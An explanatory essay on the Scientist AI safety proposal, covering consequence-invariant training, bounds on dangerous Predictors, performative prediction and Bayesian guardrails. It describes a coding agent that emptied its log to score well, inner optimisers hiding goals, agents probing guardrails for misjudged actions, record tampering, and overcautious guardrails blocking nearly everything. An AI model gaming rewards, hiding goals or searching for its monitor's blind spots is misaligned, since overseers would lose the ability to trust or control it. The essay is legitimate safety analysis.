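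Models make better use of a source's reliability when the prompt contains the evidence for it. In one experiment in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), two villagers forecast a river's level for 20 weeks, and the prompt listed every forecast and result. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster more about the river. Five of them also gave natural explanations of other village events, such as blaming a fever on goat pens, 18 to 30 points more credence when the better forecaster endorsed them. When the explanation involved spirits, that endorsement added at most 6 points.

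This may be reasonable, since predicting a river is poor evidence of knowing about spirits. The models also initially gave spiritual explanations almost no chance of being true. When Guan set the story in a world where spirits exist, those initial estimates rose, but the difference remained in four of the five models.

Another of Guan's experiments casts more doubt on the idea that models judge claims on their merits. Models rated meaningless statements that the prompt attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used New Age wording, the models mostly found the spiritual leader more credible, whereas people favoured the physicist. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, still without meaning, the models mostly switched to the physicist. They seem to have judged whether the words suited the speaker, which helps predict who would write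 a sentence but is little help in determining whether it is true. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wordings might give different results.

The prompt supplied the track records in both the village experiment and Potash's problems about sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues' models had to recall how reliable a site was and use that information without being told to. A Scientist AI would have to do both for millions of sources.

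### Falsehoods that everyone shares

These experiments are only limited evidence about a system trained on contextualised data. The models learned from text in which a fact and a false claim can look identical, so their failures don't show that LawZero's training would fail. Their successes are also inconclusive, because a model can separate facts from famous myths by learning from people who have already corrected those myths.

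The Scientist AI would have two advantages over these models. Its labelled facts would rule out many of the wrong variables that CCS can find, because a probe for "Banana" or for Alice's opinion would fail on statements known to be true. Its records of who said what would help it learn which sources make the same errors.

But few of LawZero's labelled facts would come from fields such as history or politics. Canavan and colleagues' probe had a similar gap in its training data. It was trained on easy labelled statements comparing numbers, and its output on the political statements still followed political leaning more than correctness. Adding other kinds of easy statements made little difference in a preliminary test on mathematics problems. LawZero's facts would be far more varied, so these results are a reason for concern but don't predict that its method would fail in the same way.

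Bengio and colleagues also expect a variable with the wrong meaning to fail on some paraphrase or translation. Ordinary models do not yet have a notion of truth that is stable across languages. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared how probable a claim is when the prompt describes it as factual and when it describes it as non-factual. On translations of the same claims, this comparison ranked a true claim above a false one 78% of the time in English, 58% in Hindi and 60% in Thai. An inconsistency this large would be easy to notice, but training would also have to correct it in favour of the truth.

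Widely shared falsehoods are the hardest case because truth and common belief then predict nearly the same text. Suppose people make 1,000 claims about a subject, and everyone is wrong about the same ten. On one theory, all 1,000 claims are true. On a second, 990 are true and people are mistaken about the other ten. Both theories predict what people write equally well, but the second must also specify which ten claims are wrong, which takes about 78 bits. A system that prefers short explanations will choose the first theory unless other evidence makes up the difference.

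Measurements can provide that evidence. A result that is 100 times as likely when a claim is false as when it is true provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of evidence. One such result for each of the ten claims gives 66 bits, which is not quite enough. Two for each give 133 bits, well over what the second theory needs. If all ten errors come from the same textbook, we can state the second theory by referring to the textbook instead of listing the claims. It then needs far fewer measurements, provided that the records show where people got their beliefs.

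Without measurements or other evidence that people are wrong, even a perfect Bayesian would believe all ten falsehoods. This would not be a fault in training, and more computation would not fix it. The practical risk is greater where contrary evidence exists but is scattered or hard to interpret. The calculation in bits describes an ideal reasoner, and Krestnikov's withdrawn claims suggest that real networks may not weigh explanations by their length in this way.

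## Would such a predictor have any incentive to exploit us?

A Predictor that shares a popular misconception will give wrong answers, but not for any purpose. A system with goals of its own might give false answers to influence what people do, much as the coding agent emptied its log because an empty log scored well. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that the Predictor's training gives it no reason to do this and is very unlikely to produce a goal that would by accident.

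### Training that ignores consequences

The main safeguard is *consequence-invariant training*, in which no part of the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor for the consequences of people using its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

| Forbidden | Allowed |
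|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that users like | Recording what users said, as data to explain |
| Training the Predictor to bring about an outcome | Training it to estimate whether an answer would bring that outcome about |
| Feeding the results of its own answers back into the current training run | Adding them to the dataset for a later run |
| Choosing the version that made the fewest errors after release | Choosing the version that best fits the fixed dataset |

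The ban on choosing versions by their errors after release matters because such a choice can select for influence as well as accuracy. Developers save copies of a network during training, called *checkpoints*, and pick one to use. Suppose a company releases 20 checkpoints to different customers and keeps the one whose forecasts come true most often. A checkpoint that forecasts a shop's failure may scare away the shop's customers and so turn out to be right. In an extreme version of this problem that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, an AI trained to predict well in the future could gain by making the world simpler to predict, for example by killing everyone.

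Bengio and colleagues also express the idea mathematically, as a symmetry. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in this range makes itself correct, so accuracy gives the Predictor no reason to choose one over another. It could therefore steer the counter to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the counter is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above.

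A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot favour steering the counter to +10 over −10, because its answers must stay the same when left and right are swapped throughout. It could still steer the counter to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection is stronger in situations with more such symmetries.

They prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this symmetry. An imperfect Predictor almost certainly won't have it, so they require only that training treat mirror-image Predictors alike. If training starts from a symmetric mix of networks, it must be as likely to produce a Predictor that steers to −10 as one that steers to +10. This rules out a bias towards either target, but not steering itself, so they still have to show that Predictors that steer towards harm are rare.

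### How rare is a dangerous Predictor?

The same Predictor also acts as a *guardrail* that checks each answer before it reaches users. It estimates the probability of some harm that people have specified, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), by at least a set amount. For example, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm raises the log-odds by about 0.7.

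Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if its answers, even with this check in place, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an overall limit, compared with withholding everything. They argue in three steps that training is unlikely to produce one:

- **S1.** The harms in question require many coordinated errors, or very large ones.
- **S2.** Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare among all Predictors that fit the training target equally well.
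- **S3.** Training does not seek out these rare Predictors, because nothing in it depends on the consequences of their answers.

The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each. If 1% of equally accurate Predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

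The theorem combines S2 and S3. Before training, a network's weights are random. We can sort all such random networks into narrow bands by their *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior, and find the share of dangerous Predictors in each band. The largest of these shares is R_shell. Training may then raise the share within a band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it does so in any band at any point. The result is

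P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is that the dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell in whichever band training ends up in, so the average over all bands can't be higher.

Everything depends on the two numbers, and nobody has measured either of them. The values below are invented.

| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous Predictor |
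|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 1% |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 100% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% |

A limit of 100% gives no information, so even an extremely small R_shell helps only if the factor by which training concentrates on dangerous Predictors is much smaller than the factor by which they are rare.

### Are the two numbers small?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network couldn't do except by incredible luck, and asked what evil could come from such a network. Very little could come from an ordinary one, because it can't do anything. But R_shell also covers the random networks that happen to predict almost as well as a trained one. These would be highly capable and are too rare to find by sampling, so the harmlessness of ordinary random networks isn't evidence that these are harmless too.

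The paper gives a geometric argument for these networks. Suppose a Predictor's errors can vary in 1,000 independent ways, only 10 of which matter for a particular harm, and the harm occurs only if those 10 account for at least half of the total squared error. If the errors pointed in a random direction, the probability of this would be below 1 in 10³⁵⁰. These numbers are invented, but Bengio and colleagues prove the formula for this idealised case. A real Predictor answers far more questions, which would make the probability even smaller.

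Errors in real networks often have common causes, though. Suppose that one in 100,000 equally accurate Predictors has wrongly learned that agreeing sympathetically with a user is always harmless. That misunderstanding could produce all 10,000 of the chatbot guardrail's errors, so R_shell would be at least 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence in the theorem, and they note that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors coincide with common ones. They exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their argument, but they define danger by its effects, so a shared misunderstanding with these effects would count as dangerous.

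Their case for a small C_bad is that training uses no information about which Predictors are dangerous. It depends only on quantities such as the loss and its slope, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only if these quantities happened to be correlated with danger. Consequence-invariance removes the most obvious reason for a large C_bad, but CoinRun suggests that other reasons could matter. Training there reliably favoured moving right over going for the coin, although both earned the same reward. We can't calculate a factor from this because nobody knows how common each kind of agent was among random networks, but it shows that training can strongly favour one of several equally good solutions for reasons its designers never intended.

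| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from the definitions of C_bad and R_shell | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| A practical training process can have the required symmetry | Stated as a belief, without a worked-out design |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Proved in an idealised geometry, argued for real networks |
| Training does not concentrate on them | Argued from the lack of a direct signal |
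| Answers from the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

Researchers could test some of this by training many networks, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but Bengio and colleagues accept that finding none would not establish it, because even a share of 1 in a million, which the search could miss, could be far too high.

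The paper also offers a fallback argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. This argument requires neither number, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can influence the event it is about, a problem known as *performative prediction*. Suppose a bank will fail only if its customers panic. If the Predictor announces a 5% chance of failure, people stay calm and 5% is right. If it announces 90%, they panic and withdraw their money, and 90% is right. Either forecast would be accurate, so an accurate Predictor could seemingly choose whether the bank survives.

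Bengio and colleagues reply that training never asks the Predictor to make this choice. It asks what the probability of failure would be if the system announced 5%, and what it would be if the system announced 90%. Each of these questions has one answer. The system then looks for announcements that remain correct after people react to them, which satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

where "do" means that the system makes the announcement regardless of what it would otherwise have said. Ordinary program code around the Predictor, the *scaffold*, chooses among them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If no announcement satisfies the equation exactly, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest.

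This is an improvement because it moves a decision about the bank's future from the network's weights to a rule that people can read and change. People still have to choose a good rule, and the rule needs reliable estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody has made. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls evaluating such what-if questions accurately an open problem.

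### Goals that nobody trained

Even if training never rewards consequences, a network might develop an internal process that pursues a goal and answers accurately only while accuracy serves that goal. AI safety researchers call this an *inner optimiser*. Bengio and colleagues answer that an inner optimiser can only cause harm through answers that depart from the posterior, and their bound counts every Predictor that departs from it in a dangerous way, whatever the cause. In the conference talk, Bengio also argued that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

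This reply is only as strong as the case that R_shell and C_bad are small. An inner optimiser is also a plausible common cause of many errors, since one goal could coordinate thousands of answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder. But the Predictor uses the same weights for every question, so separate answers can follow one plan without communication, just as copies of a person might make the same choice in separate rooms.

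Bengio and colleagues also argue that, because of the bound, their safety case doesn't depend on eliciting all of the network's latent knowledge. The Explainer's written statements would not reveal a goal that the network cannot put into words. But a hidden goal is harmless if it never affects an answer, and one that does must either appear in the stated explanations or create errors that increase the loss. A higher loss is a deterrent only if training gives enough weight to the questions the guardrail asks, so the paper requires a minimum share of them in training.

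The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare applies to networks that start with random weights, so it doesn't cover a Predictor fine-tuned from an existing language model. Such a model has already learned to imitate people with goals, so the patterns the argument treats as extremely rare may be common from the start.

### A bad target

The theorem measures danger by the harm expected under the posterior, which may differ from the harm that would actually occur. If the dataset contains no evidence that a certain chemical is toxic, a Predictor that recommends it may match the posterior perfectly and count as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee, along with cases where someone deliberately selects data to steer the posterior. They expect contextualisation to make ordinary data poisoning harder, because it treats a planted claim only as a record that somebody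 made the claim.

Answers that are each safe can also be unsafe together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.01. If 1,000 answers each came close to this limit and their effects added up, they would raise the log-odds by about 10, which would increase the probability of a disaster from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check the whole sequence separately, and suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget to use over time.

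The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a more basic criticism of the theory behind the guardrail. LawZero's 2024 harm bound assumes that one of the theories of the world the system considers is correct. If none is, the post argues, the bound gives no protection, not even a weaker version. Verifying the assumption would require showing that the system's model of the world is good enough to recognise harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

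This is a fair description of the formal results, and the 2026 paper makes a similar assumption. Bengio and colleagues defend it by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which should include every scientific theory anyone could write down. That makes it plausible that the set contains a correct theory, but it doesn't ensure that a neural network of limited size would ever evaluate it.

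### Pressure to add reinforcement learning

Another forum post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that a system that cannot act will always be behind those that can, because the best way to do science is to seek out information. It also claims that no one can work out what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another.

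The claim of impossibility is too strong for this design, because the Predictor's data would include the results of experiments that people have already run. Where the data fit several causal theories, the posterior is supposed to keep all of them. Bengio accepts that somebody has to run new experiments, and suggests that the Predictor could estimate which would be most informative. But the objection about competition remains, because a laboratory whose AI also runs the experiments might learn faster.

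The same post points out that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. Consequence-invariance does not prevent such an answer, because the danger comes from following the advice. The guardrail would have to detect that danger.

Companies also have a reason to break the training rules, because customers prefer some answers to others. A company that tests two versions of a Predictor on real users and keeps the more popular one has already selected for the consequences of its answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most companies would choose a safe method if it didn't make them less competitive, and he expects training to cost about the same because only the data and the objective change. Wiblin reports that critics reply that AI is advancing so fast, and catching up would cost so much, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

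*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that no theorem about training can rule out someone building an agent around the Predictor. LawZero itself intends to build one. The 2026 paper permits a scaffold that acts on explicit, audited rules, but it does not cover the safety of such agents.

### An agent that searches for the guardrail's errors

LawZero first intends to use the Predictor to check the actions of agents that other companies have trained. Suppose the coding agent proposes installations, and the Predictor blocks any that it predicts could expose customers' data. The Predictor has no incentive to let a bad one through. But the agent is rewarded for getting installations approved, so the Predictor becomes another supervisor whose mistakes the agent can exploit.

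Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than the guardrail could find actions that the guardrail misjudges, just as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. This would be even easier if the agent could learn from past rejections. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because there will always be some way past the guardrail.

One remedy is for the Predictor to estimate its own uncertainty and reject an action when its judgement is unreliable. As a made-up example, suppose the guardrail would approve one harmful plan in 10,000, and the uncertainty check catches 99% of these. One harmful plan in a million would still get through, because the Predictor is confidently wrong about it. An agent that tried a million unrelated harmful plans would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets through, so the check makes the search longer but doesn't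 end it.

Bengio's preferred remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as a single network that answers questions about both useful actions and likely harms. Training would then avoid pushing the agent towards actions whose risk the guardrail can't judge well. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier essay by Bengio, gives another reason to share a network. If the guardrail overlooks some way of causing harm, the agent overlooks it too when planning, so it can't exploit the gap on purpose. The agent could still cause that harm by accident, and this protection does not extend to an agent from another company. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics gives guarantees for the combined system, but the 2026 paper does not include that proof.

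Using the Predictor as a reward would give the agent one more proxy to exploit. The safety theorem would not cover the result, because the theorem concerns what training does to the Predictor, and here it is the agent that training rewards for consequences.

### Asking every plausible theory

To leave no dangerous errors for an agent to find, a guardrail would have to be either right or too cautious about every possible action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound of this kind for an ideal Bayesian system. The system has several theories of the world, one of which is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the right one, so the system relies on the theory that predicts the most harm, which can only make it too cautious. It can leave out some theories because the data make them much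 less plausible than others.

In an example with invented numbers, an ordinary guardrail blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm, and three theories disagree about one of the coding agent's installations.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The software is safe | 90% | 1% |
| It has a minor security hole | 9% | 20% |
| It has a serious security hole | 1% | 90% |

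The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 90% = 3.6%, so the ordinary guardrail allows the installation. The cautious guardrail keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps.

If α is 0.5, it keeps only the first theory and allows the installation. If α is 0.05, it also keeps the theory of a minor security hole, which puts the chance of harm at 20%, so it blocks the installation. If α is 0.005, it keeps all three theories, and the estimated chance of harm rises to 90%.

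The main theorem concerns how small α must be. If

α < δ × (starting probability of the true theory)

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true chance of harm, for any action at any time. The proof uses the fact that the true theory is unlikely to look very bad. On average, 1 divided by its probability does not rise as data come in. The researchers compare this to a share price that is not expected to rise. If such a share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its price, an investor could make money on average by buying it and waiting for that to happen. So there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory ever falls to a twentieth of its starting probability, and otherwise it stays among the theories the guardrail keeps.

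The bound covers all actions simultaneously, so an agent gains nothing by searching through them. This is much stronger than a guarantee that errors are rare on typical questions. The bound also does not require the data to be independent, so it still holds when the agent's own behaviour influences what the system learns.

The bound also helps with tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the records are right, the data can't distinguish between the two theories, just as the agent with the magic box couldn't distinguish between the number on the box and the number the camera saw. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories. If the true theory counts interference with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, before there are any false records to mislead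 it.

### What caution costs

The researchers tested their guardrails on a simulated agent choosing between ten slot machines, whose average payouts depended on one of 1,024 possible rules. Any payout above a certain level made the machine explode, which ended the game. High rewards therefore came with danger, as when profit conflicts with safety. The agent had up to 25 turns to learn which rule applied, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

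With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, while with α close to 1 it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over the theories, sometimes with less reward and more deaths, and sometimes the reverse. On actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

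The theorem requires the settings that block nearly everything. With 1,024 equally likely rules and a guarantee that holds 95% of the time, α has to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. For a theory of the real world, α would have to be far smaller. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and the starting beliefs halve the probability for each bit, α must be below about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁴. The guardrail would have to keep considering any false theory until the data had made it that improbable. The data would never rule out some false theories, because they agree with all of it and differ from the true theory only in predicting harm from harmless actions that nobody has tried. The researchers list limiting this overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a human mentor could show the system which actions are safe.

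The permitted risk per action also has to be small. Even a guardrail that used the true rule allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because taking 25 such risks gives a 93% chance of dying.

The simulated agent never tried to get around its guardrail, and with only 1,024 rules the computer could calculate every probability exactly. A real system would need a neural network to estimate them. Bengio explains that if the network includes a theory the data don't support, the guardrail becomes too cautious, but leaving out a plausible theory that predicts harm is worse because the guardrail can then be confidently wrong. Generating more theories with the same network doesn't reveal the omission, because the network gives the missing theory too low a probability to produce it.

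Bengio proposes searching beyond the network's own suggestions and making sure that it considers every theory in the scientific literature. It would then overlook only dangers that people have also overlooked. That would be a high standard for checking today's coding agents, but it would be less reassuring for an agent that knows more science than its supervisors. The 2024 paper leaves open how to make sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the network's risk estimates.
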